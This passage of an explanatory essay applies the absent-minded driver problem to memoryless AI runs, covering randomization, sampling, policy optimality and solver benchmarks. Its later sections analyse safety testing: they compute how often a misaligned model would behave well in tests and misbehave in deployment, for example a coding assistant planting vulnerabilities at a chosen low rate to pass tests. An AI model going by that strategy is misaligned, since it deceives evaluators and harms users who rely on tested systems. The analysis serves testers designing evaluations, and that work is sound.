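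Let each copy send it with probability p. A particular copy is the only sender with probability p(1 − p)^(N−1), and any of the N copies could be that one, so the expected payoff is

N p (1 − p)^(N−1).

Its slope is N(1 − p)^(N−2)(1 − Np), which is positive when p is below 1/N and negative when p is above 1/N. The best policy is therefore to send the report with probability 1/N, which means the copies send one report on average.

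| Copies | Best probability of sending | No report | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

As N grows, the chance of success falls towards 1/e, or about 0.368, so a hundred copies that cannot communicate do almost as well as ten. This policy is also action-optimal. If the other copies follow it, sending the report succeeds when all of them stay silent, and staying silent succeeds when exactly one of them sends it. Both events have probability (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), so neither action is better than the other.

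The designer needs to know N to choose the best p. If the designer sets p at 1/10 and the scheduler starts a hundred copies, the chance of exactly one report is about 3 in 10,000. The best p also depends on the payoffs. If duplicates did no harm, the copies would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is highest when every copy sends the report.

A single coin toss at the outset doesn't help here either. If the scheduler puts the result in every prompt, all the copies still do the same thing, and the payoff is still 0.

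### A coin on the seat

A coin can also help the driver by serving mainly as a memory aid. In 2010, a pseudonymous commenter on the economist Steve Landsburg's blog described such a trick and credited it to Aumann and colleagues. The attribution is uncertain because it rests on that comment alone, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Before setting out, the driver puts a coin on the seat with a random side up. If he sees tails at an intersection, he exits. If he sees heads, he continues and turns the coin over.

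On half his trips, the coin starts with heads up. He passes the first exit, turns the coin to tails and takes the second exit home, for a payoff of 4. On the other half, it starts with tails up, and he takes the first exit into the disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. He averages 2, compared with 4/3 for the best policy without the coin.

The improvement comes from memory, because the coin lets the driver's first action affect what he sees at the second intersection. Under this rule, he sees heads only at the first intersection. He sees tails equally often at each, so when he sees tails he can't tell which one he is at, and he can do slightly better by sometimes continuing. If he continues on tails with probability 1/6 and leaves the coin as it is, his average payoff rises to 49/24, or about 2.04.

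Another commenter objected that a memory device should get him home every time. It does if he deliberately starts with the coin heads up, and he then gets 4 on every trip. One bit of memory therefore raises his expected payoff by 2⅔ if he can set it in the bar, and by about 0.7 if chance sets it. Piccione and Rubinstein's ban on outside memory devices excludes both versions.

Cabello and Calsamiglia, in *Quantum entanglement, indistinguishability, and the absent-minded driver's problem*, ask how correlated the driver's two choices can be if he can't remember the first. He can't carry a coin, but he may leave a device at each intersection before he sets out, as long as nothing he can do there tells him which intersection it is. If the two devices work as independent coins, his average payoff is at most 4/3. If each shows "continue" or "exit" with equal probability and the two always disagree,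 he gets home on half his trips and his average payoff is 2.

Under their rules, 2 is also the maximum. Any pair of devices that hides the driver's location is equivalent to a lottery over three arrangements. Both devices show "continue", which is worth 1, both show "exit", which is worth 0, or they disagree, with each order equally likely, which is worth 2. The average of these values cannot exceed 2, for the same reason that mixed strategies bring no gain. The seat coin can exceed 2 only because heads reveals the driver's location.

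Cabello and Calsamiglia build their devices from entangled quantum particles, whose results disagree without either being settled in advance. They argue that ordinary devices would not work, because someone has to arrange the disagreement beforehand, and a driver who knew the arrangement could recognize each intersection by its result. A pseudo-random number generator has this weakness because a starting number, called the seed, determines its output.

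Their strictness makes sense for a puzzle about what an agent could learn in principle, but a company running a memoryless model has no reason to be that strict. The scheduler in the server case can shuffle two tickets, one marked "restart" and one marked "leave alone", and put one in each prompt. The company then gets 6 every night, compared with 3.6 from the best policy without tickets. With a hundred copies and a single "send" ticket, exactly one copy sends the report. Only the scheduler has to remember anything, namely which tickets it has handed out.

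### Fresh coins and shared coins in language models

Piccione and Rubinstein pointed out that a driver may have no coin to flip, but a language model can randomize if its developer turns on sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate procedure picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it allows only pure strategies.

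Greedy decoding can turn a small difference in probability into a fixed action. *Heads or Tails* (2025), a theoretical study of when a language model can be said to simulate something, uses the example of a model that simulates a coin and gives heads a slightly higher probability than tails. With greedy decoding, the model answers "Heads" to every prompt. With top-2 sampling, it sometimes answers "Tails", because each answer is drawn from the two most probable tokens in proportion to their probabilities. But sampling cannot correct a model whose probabilities are wrong.

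Sampling randomizes each run separately only if the runs draw their random numbers independently. If a developer fixes the seed to make results repeatable, two runs on the same prompt will produce the same text, apart from small numerical differences between machines. A shared seed therefore turns the policy into a mixed strategy, in which one random draw decides for every run. In the server case, a model that restarts with probability 2/5 has an expected payoff of 3.6 if the episodes draw independently. With a shared seed, both episodes restart the server 40 per cent of the time, for a payoff of 0, and both leave it alone 60 per cent of the time, for a payoff of 2. The expected payoff is then 1.2, less than the 2 the company would get from never restarting.

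Independent sampling lets a memoryless model randomize, but training determines how likely each choice is. A developer who wants a particular probability can state it in the prompt and ask the model to choose accordingly. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Flipping Against All Odds*. They told each of four models that it had no random number generator and asked it for a 0 or a 1 with a stated probability. They used 101 probabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and sent the prompt for each one 100 times. The queries were independent, like the episodes of a memoryless model. They repeated the test with four wordings, some giving the probability of only one digit and others giving both.

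The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probability and how often the model followed it. Each figure is Xiao and colleagues' summed error divided by 101.

| Model | Best wording | Worst wording | Average of four wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 | 25 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 16 | 30 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 | 23 | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19 | 22 | 20 |

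A perfect sampler would show an average gap of about 3 points, because 100 draws rarely match a probability exactly. A model that always gave the likelier digit would show a gap of about 25 points. So the four models were closer to not randomizing than to randomizing correctly. They date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

The models failed even though they understood the task. Xiao and colleagues gave Llama sets of 100 digits from an ordinary random number generator and asked whether each set came from a stated probability. It mostly answered correctly. When they put Llama's own samples through the same test, these often did not match the probabilities it had been asked to follow and contained too many 1s. Changing the wording halved Llama's error, but the best wording for Llama was not the best for every model. Asking the models to reason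 for up to 500 words before answering did not reliably help either.

The loss from an error of this size depends on the problem. The driver's payoff is fairly flat near its peak. If he misses 2/3 by 20 percentage points in either direction, his average falls from 1.33 to 1.21, which is still better than the 1 he gets from always continuing. The same error in the server case lowers the payoff from 3.6 to 3.2, against 2 for the best fixed action. The loss is larger for the ten copies that should send one report. If each sends it with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, the chance of exactly one report falls from 0.39 to 0.12. All of these results still beat the best pure strategy, so randomizing with the wrong probabilities can still help. A model that always gives the likelier answer gets no benefit, because that is a pure strategy.

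Xiao and colleagues reduced the error by adapting rejection sampling, a standard statistical technique, so that part of the randomness comes from outside the model. Suppose the driver's model should exit with probability 1/3. Ordinary software proposes "exit" or "continue" with equal probability. The model should accept every proposal to continue and half the proposals to exit, and the software proposes again after each rejection. Accepted proposals to continue are then twice as common as accepted proposals to exit, as the plan requires. The prompt describes the target and the proposal in words, and the model decides whether to accept. For Llama, this cut the average gap from 20 points to 6. The model still has to do some randomizing itself when it decides which proposals to reject.

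A developer can also do the randomizing in software, so that the model doesn't have to. The researcher Wei Dai describes such an agent in a forum post about the paper by Aumann and colleagues. The agent receives a new random string at each intersection. It works out which rule for responding to strings has the highest expected payoff for the whole trip, which is to exit on a third of the possible strings. One reader thought the driver's case refuted a claim, which the reader attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, that removing the randomness from an algorithm can always improve it. Dai's version suggests the narrower conclusion that the agent's rule can be deterministic, with the same string always leading to the same action, but its input has to vary from one visit to the next.

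The same arrangement works for a language model under greedy decoding. The developer puts a random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt and tells the model to exit if the number is below 1/3. The model only has to compare two numbers, which it can do far more reliably than it can choose at random. The developer must draw the number separately for each run, because if every prompt has the same number, the runs all act alike and can at best match the best fixed action on average.

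## When several policies are action-optimal

When ten copies of a model must send exactly one report between them, the best policy is for each copy to send it with probability 1/10. Suppose instead that every copy always sends it. The recipient discards all ten reports as errors, so the payoff is 0. This policy is action-optimal too, because a copy that stayed silent would still leave nine reports, and the recipient would discard those as well. (With only two copies the policy fails the test, since one silent copy leaves exactly one report.)

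The driver and the server model do not face this problem, because each has a single action-optimal policy, which is also planning-optimal. In general, every planning-optimal policy is action-optimal, but an action-optimal policy can be far from planning-optimal.

### Why the best plan always passes

Piccione and Rubinstein prove the positive half of this at the end of their 1997 paper. The test for action-optimality ignores information sets that the policy never reaches.

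The proof starts with a policy that fails the test. At one of its information sets, the policy sometimes takes action A although taking B at a single visit would do better. The proof then changes the policy by moving a small probability ε from A to B at every visit to this set. If the path to some end point takes B three times in this set, the expected payoff contains the cube of B's probability. The slope of a cube is three times the square, which counts each of the three visits once. This is why, as noted for the causal thirder, the slope of the expected payoff is the average number of visits times the value of the action at a single visit. Moving ε from A to B therefore changes the expected payoff by about ε times the average number of visits times the gain from taking B at one visit. All three factors are positive, so the new policy beats the old one, and the old one was not the best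 plan.

The argument also covers an agent that acts in an environment with no fixed last move and responds only to its latest observation, as long as the expected number of steps is finite.

If an agent can randomize, some policy always has the highest expected payoff, and that policy is action-optimal. An action-optimal policy may not have the highest expected payoff, though, because action optimality depends on the slope of expected payoff, which describes only the effect of small changes to the policy.

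### A highway with three stable policies

Change the payoffs on the highway, so that the first exit pays 1, the second exit pays 0 and the motel at the end pays 2. The driver should obviously never exit. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is

U(p) = (1 − p) + 2p² = 1 − p + 2p².

Its slope is 4p − 1. By the same steps as on the original highway, the gain from continuing rather than exiting at an intersection is (4p − 1)/(1 + p). Three policies are action-optimal.

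| Policy: continue with probability | Chance of being at the first intersection | Value of exiting now | Value of continuing now | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 4/5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The middle policy has the lowest expected payoff of any policy on this highway. It is still action-optimal because the slope of the payoff curve is zero at the bottom as well as at the top.

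The policy of always exiting is harder to dismiss, since a driver who follows it has a positive reason to keep doing so. He is certain that he is at the first intersection. If he continues, he will exit at the second, as his policy requires, and get 0 instead of 1. To do better he would have to continue at both intersections, but he controls only one of those choices on a single visit. If he raised his continue-probability from 0 to δ at both intersections, his expected payoff would change by −δ + 2δ², where the first term comes from giving up the first exit and the second from the trips that reach the motel. The change raises his expected payoff only when δ is above 1/2. Even if the motel paid 1,000, a driver who expected to exit at the second intersection would still lose by continuing past the first.

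This can also happen without absentmindedness. Suppose the forgetful footballer has no goalkeeper to beat, and a goal on the right is worth 2 while a goal on the left is worth 1. "Left, then left" is action-optimal because changing either pick alone makes her miss, but "right, then right" would earn twice as much. Piccione and Rubinstein give a similar example.

Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend the test to games with several players. They prove that every finite game has at least one combination of policies that passes. Nash equilibrium, the usual standard, lacks this guarantee when players forget and each must use a policy. In their example, a forgetful driver is fleeing a policeman, who waits either at the first exit or at the end of the highway, and a camera always catches her at the second exit. Against any behaviour of the policeman,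 one of her two fixed actions beats every mixture of them. But whichever fixed action she chooses, he can wait where it takes her, so no Nash equilibrium exists.

The one-visit test does have solutions here. In one strange solution, the driver always exits and the policeman always waits at the first exit. He has no reason to move. She would escape every time by always continuing, but if she continues only once, the camera catches her at the second exit, so she has no reason to change either. Lambert and colleagues say that their standard is reasonable only to the extent that one accepts its view that a player controls only her immediate action.

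### Recomputing the plan at each visit

A driver who plans in the bar, as Aumann and colleagues recommend, avoids the bad policies. He would choose never to exit and would find no reason to change his mind on the road. The problem arises only for an agent that has the one-visit test but no plan, or that already follows a bad policy.

An evidential halfer also avoids the trap on this highway. If he has been exiting, he rates a switch to continuing as though he made it at both intersections, and finds that it is worth 2. But this coordinates only visits that look the same. Tewolde and colleagues show the limit with a small problem from their 2023 paper. An agent meets one information set, sometimes twice, where it can go left, centre or right. It may then meet another, where it chooses X or Y. Writing l and r for the probabilities of left and right, and x and y for those of X and Y, the expected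 payoff is

5lrx + ry.

| Policy | Expected payoff | Causal thirder keeps it | Evidential halfer keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always centre, then X | 0 | Yes | No |
| Always right, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Left or right with probability 1/2 each, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

The causal thirder keeps going to the centre because the payoff of 5 requires going left once and right once, and he cannot do both in one visit. The evidential halfer leaves this policy because mixing left and right at every visit is worth 1.25. He would not discover this by comparing only fixed actions, because going left, centre or right for certain is worth 0 if X follows.

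Even the evidential halfer does not deviate from "always right, then Y". While Y is fixed, the payoff is r, so going right every time is best. While going right is fixed, X earns nothing. Reaching 1.25 requires changing the choices at both information sets together. For a model, the two information sets correspond to two differently worded prompts whose answers have to fit each other.

An agent that recomputes the best plan for the whole problem at every visit would find the 1.25 policy, and on the modified highway it would never exit. A causal reasoner can legitimately coordinate this way. It needs no memory, because the structure of the problem is available at every visit, and it needs no control over other visits. The driver only has to predict that he will do the same calculation at the other intersection, which follows from the premise of Aumann and colleagues that the same reasoning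 holds at both. Given that prediction, continuing is worth 2 and exiting is worth 0.5, so his causal judgement supports the plan.

But the premise fits the bad policy just as well, since a driver who expects to exit at every intersection is also right to think that he reasons alike at both. If he has a fixed habit of exiting and recomputes the plan on one occasion only, he will continue past the first exit, exit at the second and get 0. Recomputing therefore helps only if the agent has good grounds to expect that it will recompute on its other visits too. A person may be unsure about this, but for copies of one model that receive the same prompt, it depends on how the model works, and a developer can test it. When the expectation is well founded, recomputing does not seem to require any illegitimate assumption about control.

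Ties cause a further problem. Suppose two copies must each answer A or B and earn 1 if their answers match. "Always A" and "always B" are equally good plans, so if each copy recomputes the plan and picks between them at random, their answers will match only half the time. A fixed rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first in alphabetical order, solves this. Lambert and colleagues accept that a theorist will sometimes want to give the player more control than their standard allows, and that the standard can fail to remove an arguably unrealistic equilibrium. Finally, the calculation itself can be too long for any agent to carry out.

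### Where gradient methods stop

To find the best policy, a planner has to maximize a polynomial whose variables are probabilities. The usual method is to start from some policy, compute the slope in each probability, take a small step uphill and repeat. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the policies at which such a method can stop are exactly the action-optimal ones. These are called KKT points, after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. At a KKT point, the slope for every action in use at an information set is at least as large as the slope for any other action there, so no small shift of probability from one action to another raises the payoff to first order.

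On the modified highway, a gradient method with a step size of 0.1 moves from p to p + 0.1 × (4p − 1), staying between 0 and 1. If it starts at 0.3, it moves to 0.32, then 0.348, and ends at 1. If it starts at 0.2, it moves to 0.18, then 0.152, and ends at 0. If it starts at exactly 1/4, it stays there. If the starting point is uniformly random, the method has a one-in-four chance of ending at 0, where the driver always exits.

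A KKT point need not be a local maximum. In the problem with X and Y, always going to the centre is a KKT point, but moving a small probability ε from centre to left and right in equal parts raises the payoff by 5ε²/4. Because this gain is proportional to ε², the slope at ε = 0 is zero, and a gradient method that starts there stays there.

So if a developer adjusts a model's choice probabilities by following the slope of the total payoff over all episodes, and training can set each probability freely, then training can stop only at policies that a causal thirder would keep. This is true whatever the model believes about which episode it is in. The developer cannot tell from this which of those policies training will reach.

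### How hard the best plan is to find

With perfect recall, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the decision tree. Forgetting removes this guarantee. Tewolde and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy has an expected payoff of at least a given target. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe does not exist.

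Finding the planning-optimal policy is NP-hard even when the tree has only one information set and no path is longer than three moves. The highway example has only two actions, so the payoff is a curve in one variable and its highest point is easy to find. Other trees with one information set and short paths can have hundreds of actions, and the planner then has to search a space with hundreds of dimensions. The problem is also NP-hard for agents that forget without being absentminded.

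The problem remains hard even if a rough answer is enough. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and either some policy reaches the target or every policy falls short of it by at least 0.1. Deciding which is the case is still NP-complete.

Finding some action-optimal policy is easier. Tewolde and colleagues show that it is CLS-complete for problems such as the driver's, where they can set a lower bound on how often the agent visits any information set that it reaches at all. CLS (continuous local search) contains problems that must have a solution because a climb through a bounded, continuous region has to stop somewhere. A problem is CLS-complete if it is in CLS and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Computer scientists know of no such method, but CLS problems are probably not as hard as NP-hard ones.

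That result concerns very precise solutions, where the permitted error can shrink exponentially as the tree grows. With a looser tolerance, gradient methods find an approximately action-optimal policy in polynomial time. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) find a similar pattern for the policies that an evidential halfer would keep. If the number of actions at each information set is fixed, finding such a policy to high precision is complete for PLS, a related class of local search problems over discrete options, and finding one to a looser tolerance takes polynomial time.

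Finding an action-optimal policy is easier than finding the best one. Deciding whether some action-optimal policy reaches a given payoff is also NP-hard, because the best action-optimal policy is the best plan. An agent that recomputes its plan at every visit may therefore have to rely on an approximate method, and if each visit starts that method from a different random point, different visits may arrive at different plans. A developer can avoid this by computing the plan once and writing it into the prompt.

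### Solvers on 61 problems

These are worst-case results, and typical problems may be easier. Tewolde and colleagues tested this in 2026 with a benchmark of 61 problems, whose trees range from 86 nodes to 23 million. Some problems model testing an agent in simulation, and others are random trees. In a third set, the agent searches a network of candidates for the members of hidden groups. For privacy, it forgets every unsuitable candidate it has picked, like a Battleship player who remembers hits but not misses.

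They compared Gurobi, a commercial exact solver, with seven methods that look only for action-optimal policies. If it finishes, Gurobi guarantees the best plan up to a tiny error. Among the seven, projected gradient descent takes a step along the slope and then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. Its optimistic variant also uses the previous slope to forecast the next, and AMSGrad adapts its step sizes to earlier slopes.

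The other four methods belong to a family called regret matching, which researchers had used mainly for two-player games such as poker. For each action, the method keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current mixture. The next policy takes each action with probability proportional to its total, ignoring actions with negative totals. This requires no choice of step size. A variant, RM+, resets negative totals to zero at every step. On the original highway, RM+ starts from a continue-probability of 0.5 and moves to 1, 0.2, 0.656 and then 0.664, close to the best plan of 2/3.

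Each method ran from 12 random starting points, usually for up to four hours. Tewolde and colleagues gave the gradient methods an advantage by trying several settings, 27 of them for AMSGrad, and reporting only the fastest. The table shows how often each method converged and how often it found the highest payoff of any method, including ties.

| Method | Converged | Highest payoff |
|---|---|---|
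| Gurobi | 28% | 36% |
| Projected gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad | 98% | 61% |
| Regret matching | 84% | 70% |
| RM+ | 90% | 70% |
| Predictive regret matching | 79% | 74% |
| Predictive RM+ | 80% | 70% |

Gurobi did not finish on any simulation problem with more than about 100,000 nodes, or on any other problem with more than about 20,000. On the largest trees it produced no policy. RM+ was often much faster than projected gradient descent, taking 7 minutes instead of 45 on a simulation problem with four million nodes. AMSGrad converged most often, but sometimes to a worse policy.

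The payoffs depended on the kind of problem. The next table gives four examples. Gurobi ran out of time on all four, so its figures are for the best policies it had found by then.

| Problem | Gurobi | Projected gradient descent | AMSGrad | RM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 540,000 nodes | 6.41 | 8.54 | 8.54 | 8.54 |
| Hidden groups, 2.2 million nodes | None | 16.20 | 15.87 | 16.36 |
| Random, 35,000 nodes | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
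| Random, 42,000 nodes | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

On the simulation problems, all seven local methods reached the same payoff, which matched Gurobi's wherever Gurobi finished. This suggests that bad stable policies are rare in problems with that structure, or at least that random starting points seldom lead to them. But on a random tree with 7,000 nodes, the local methods stopped at 0.49 or 0.50, while Gurobi took 25 minutes to establish that the best payoff was 0.53. For the larger problems with hidden groups, nobody knows the best payoff, so we can only compare the methods with each other.

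When Tewolde and colleagues first ran these experiments, regret matching had no guarantee of reaching an action-optimal policy. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) provides that guarantee for RM+. Plain regret matching also converged on most of the benchmark, but it can take exponentially long in the worst case.

No guarantee of this kind says anything about the payoff, and Tewolde and colleagues construct problems where the local methods do very badly. In one, the payoff is 16p²(1 − p)², which is highest at p = 1/2. Gradient descent finds the peak if it starts nearby. Regret matching jumps to 0 or 1 on its first step, where the payoff and the slope are both zero, and stays there. Another problem defeats every method. Its payoff is

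(p^k − ε)²/ε,

where ε is a small number and 2k is the largest number of visits. With ε = 0.01 and k = 100, the payoff is 0.01 at p = 0 and about 98 at p = 1. The curve slopes down towards p = 0 from every starting point below about 0.955, so a method that starts at random has a 95 per cent chance of ending at the policy worth 0.01. This is the modified highway stretched to 200 visits. The prize depends on all the visits going the right way, so a small change at each of them does nothing useful unless the policy is already close to the best one.

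All these solvers are given the whole decision tree, whereas a model in training usually has to learn by trial and error. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, trained agents to reach the bottom right corner of a four-cell grid. The agent cannot see which cell it is in, but it can ask whether it is in the left half, and it forgets the answer after its next move. The best policy with fixed actions asks before every move, then goes right from the left half and down from the right half.

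Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, found this policy in only 3 per cent of runs and mostly settled on repeating one move forever. When the agent could see its cell, it found the best policy in 50 per cent of runs. These figures pool many settings of the algorithm, some of them poor, and in some versions of the task a randomized policy would beat the one Kohler and colleagues were looking for. But when they changed the task so that the agent's moves no longer affected the next state, which makes it equivalent to a fully observed problem, learning consistently found the best policy.

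## Independent runs, tests, partial clues and private goals

Most memoryless runs never affect one another, so the conflict between plan and choice does not arise for them. A developer can find out whether it might arise by asking whether the number of runs depends on what the model does, and whether the value of one run's answer depends on what the other runs answer.

| How the runs interact | Example | Can randomizing help? | Reasoning that agrees with the best plan |
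|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs, payoffs add up | Separate customer requests | No | Any belief with CDT or EDT |
| Chance sets the number, payoffs add up | A job that runs once per incoming file | No | CDT with the frequency belief, EDT with the halfer belief |
| Fixed number of runs, one joint outcome | The two server runs, the single report | Sometimes | Any belief with either rule, though CDT may also keep worse policies |
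| The model's choices decide whether later runs happen | The driver, tests before deployment | Sometimes | CDT with the frequency belief, EDT with the halfer belief |

### Runs whose payoffs add up

Suppose N runs happen whatever the model does, and the total payoff is the sum of what the runs earn. Each run may face circumstances that the model cannot see. Write T(a) for what all N runs would earn together if every one of them took action a. If each run takes action a with probability x(a), the expected total is the sum, over all the actions, of

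x(a) × T(a).

This is a weighted average of the totals T(a), so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The best plan is to take the action with the largest total every time, and randomizing can at most match it.

A single run reaches the same answer. Under both beliefs, it has a 1/N chance of being in each position, so the expected value of action a is T(a)/N plus whatever the other runs earn, which does not depend on its choice. A run that assumes all the others make the same choice values action a at T(a) instead, which ranks the actions the same way. There are also no bad stable policies, because what an action adds does not depend on what the other runs do.

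Suppose a thousand refund requests have identical wording and 60 per cent are genuine. Approving a genuine request earns 3 and approving a false one loses 4, so approval earns 0.2 on average. Approving them all earns 200, while approving each one on a fair coin toss earns 100 on average.

If chance sets the number of runs, randomizing still gains nothing, but a run's belief can now affect its choice, as it did for Beauty's bets. When a job runs more often on some nights than on others, a causal run with the halfer belief gives too little weight to the nights with more runs and may reject an action that is beneficial on average.

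The payoffs of separate runs add up less often than they seem to. In Tewolde and colleagues' phone example, what the operator learns from one phone depends on what the others show, so the operator wants variety. Risk also matters, because a company that could not survive a thousand errors doesn't value each run separately. If one hidden fact makes the same answer wrong in all thousand runs, a fixed rule that gives that answer produces a thousand errors. Mixing the answers doesn't raise the expected total, but it makes the worst outcome less severe.

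### Tests the model cannot tell from deployment

The driver's problem has the same structure as a safety test. The first intersection is the test, the second is deployment, and continuing stands for behaving well. A model whose aims conflict with its developer's gets 0 if it misbehaves in the test, because the developer then never deploys it. It gets 4 if it behaves well in the test and then misbehaves in deployment, and 1 if it never misbehaves.

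Now put k tests before deployment. A model that behaves well with probability p in every episode passes them all with probability p^k, so its expected payoff is

p^k × (4 − 3p) = 4p^k − 3p^(k+1).

The slope is zero at p = 4k/(3(k + 1)), which is 2/3 for one test, 8/9 for two and 1 for three. With more than three tests the formula exceeds 1, so the best p stays at 1. The table also shows what the tester sees. Its last column assumes that an aligned model always passes and that the tester began with even odds that the model was misaligned, meaning that it has such conflicting aims.

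| Tests | Probability of behaving well | Tests catch the model | Model misbehaves in deployment | Chance that a model that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 2/3 | 33% | 22% | 40% |
| 2 | 8/9 | 21% | 9% | 44% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Each added test makes deployment safer, but adding tests beyond the first makes them catch the model less often. With three tests the misaligned model behaves perfectly, so its clean record is no evidence about its aims. Deployment then stays safe only as long as the model cannot tell it apart from a test.

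A model that always behaves well goes through k tests and one deployment, so it assigns probability 1/(k + 1) to being in deployment. Misbehaving now is worth 4/(k + 1), and behaving well is worth 1. These values are equal at k = 3, so three tests are enough.

With two or more tests, always misbehaving is also action-optimal. If the model behaved well in just one run, it would pass one test but then return to its policy and fail the next, so the payoff is 0 either way. This bad but stable policy helps the tester, who catches the model at the first test.

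The prediction depends on how the model reasons. An evidential thirder counts a trip to deployment k + 1 times, so it rates a policy by k + 1 times its expected payoff, divided by the average number of episodes. With two tests, it would behave well with a probability of only about 0.73. Making it behave well for certain would take six tests, compared with three for the planner.

### What the tester gets from more tests

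The value of 1 for good behaviour in deployment is a strong assumption, because it means that the model likes being deployed even if it does nothing it wants there. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, leave this value open. Count misbehaving in deployment as 1, no deployment as 0, and behaving well in deployment as u. The best probability of behaving well is then

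k / ((k + 1)(1 − u)),

again capped at 1. Setting u = 1/4 gives the driver's numbers. The next table shows the probability that the misaligned model passes every test.

| Tests | u = 1/4 | u = 0 | u = −1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 100% | 42% | 22% |
| 10 | 100% | 39% | 4% |
| 100 | 100% | 37% | Practically 0 |

Enough tests make a model behave well if it prefers being deployed and behaving well to not being deployed, and expose it if it has the opposite preference. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, call these the disciplining effect and the screening effect. They study the kind of model in the last column, which loses 1 by behaving well in deployment and gains R by misbehaving. However many tests such a model faces, its probability of behaving well never exceeds R/(R + 1), because above that its expected payoff from deployment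 would be negative.

Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the middle column with the example of a coding assistant that a company runs on 1,000 tests and then uses 10,000 times. The assistant can write secure code or plant a vulnerability, and the odds that it is misaligned start out even. If a misaligned assistant plants vulnerabilities in 1 per cent of tasks, whatever the stakes, a clean test record leaves less than a 1 in 20,000 chance that the assistant is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant can choose its rate, it plants a vulnerability in about one in a thousand tasks. It then passes the tests with probability 37 per cent and, after passing, plants ten vulnerabilities on average. In this case, a clean test record leaves a 27 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned.

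The number of uses does not affect the best rate, because it multiplies every payoff by the same factor. Under the frequency belief, about 85 per cent of the assistant's runs are in deployment. It still holds back, because it loses all 10,000 uses if it fails a single test.

Honest mistakes make the result harder to interpret. An aligned assistant that slips once in a thousand tasks also passes 1,000 tests only 37 per cent of the time, so a rule that rejects any failure would not distinguish it from the strategic one. Kovařík and colleagues also raise the opposite problem: if some harmful conduct looks the same to the tester as good conduct, extra tests do nothing to deter it.

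Testers can also choose a less strict rule. Suppose the developer gains 1 from good behaviour in deployment and loses 1 from bad, while the misaligned model gains 4 from misbehaving and loses 1 from behaving. The model will accept behaving well up to 80 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues show that with many tests the developer can get it to behave well almost that often, by deploying it only if it passes a share of tests set just under 80 per cent. Deploying a misaligned model is then worth about 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the developer. With even odds of misalignment, the developer expects about 0.8, compared with 0.5 from screening out every misaligned model.

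This works only if the developer can commit to the rule. Without commitment, a developer who expected the model to behave well 80 per cent of the time would deploy it whatever the tests showed, and a model that foresaw this would stop behaving well. In equilibrium the developer can get no more than 0.5.

Forgetting matters even more when the developer cannot commit to a testing plan. If the developer draws the number of tests at random, a model that remembers its tests can still be unsure whether the next task is real. But the developer must then sometimes deploy the model after few or no tests, and will not want to when the time comes. Chen and colleagues prove that, without commitment, testing a model that remembers its tests is useless.

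### Simulation problems in the 2026 benchmark

The simulation problems in Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark belong to this family. The benchmark fixes the tester's behaviour in advance and treats it as chance, which leaves a single-agent decision problem. After each test the agent passes, the tester runs another with a set probability, up to a maximum number of tests. If the agent ever acts badly in simulation, it gets a constant payoff, usually 0.

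In their simplest example the agent gets 10 for acting badly in deployment and 1 for acting well, and the tester simulates with probability 4/5, at most twice. There are no tests with probability 5/25, one with probability 4/25 and two with probability 16/25. If the agent acts well with probability p, its expected payoff is

(10 − 9p)(5 + 4p + 16p²)/25.

The curve has two peaks. Always acting badly is worth 2, because one agent in five reaches deployment untested. The best policy is to act well with probability p = 0.55, which is worth 2.43. The lowest point between the peaks is at p = 0.02, so a gradient method ends at the worse peak only if it starts very close to it. This may be why gradient descent and regret matching gave the same payoffs on the benchmark's simulation problems. Under the best policy, the tests catch the agent just over half the time, and it acts badly in deployment 22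 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if it always acted badly.

The larger problems have several scenarios and several rounds of deployment. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that faces tests in the city, on the highway, off-road and in bad weather. An agent may behave in one scenario in the hope of misbehaving in another. The driver's payoffs show how much this can matter. Give the model one test in each of two scenarios, then let it meet each scenario once in deployment, with payoffs of 4 and 1 as before. If it behaves well with probabilities p and q, it expects

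pq × (8 − 3p − 3q),

which is highest at p = q = 8/9. With one scenario and one test the figure was 2/3. A failure in either scenario now costs the model both deployments, so each test also disciplines its behaviour in the other scenario.

### When a run has a clue

Everything so far assumes that the model learns nothing about where it is. Now put up a sign at the first intersection on a fraction s of trips. A driver who sees it knows where he is and continues. Without a sign, he continues with probability p. His expected payoff is

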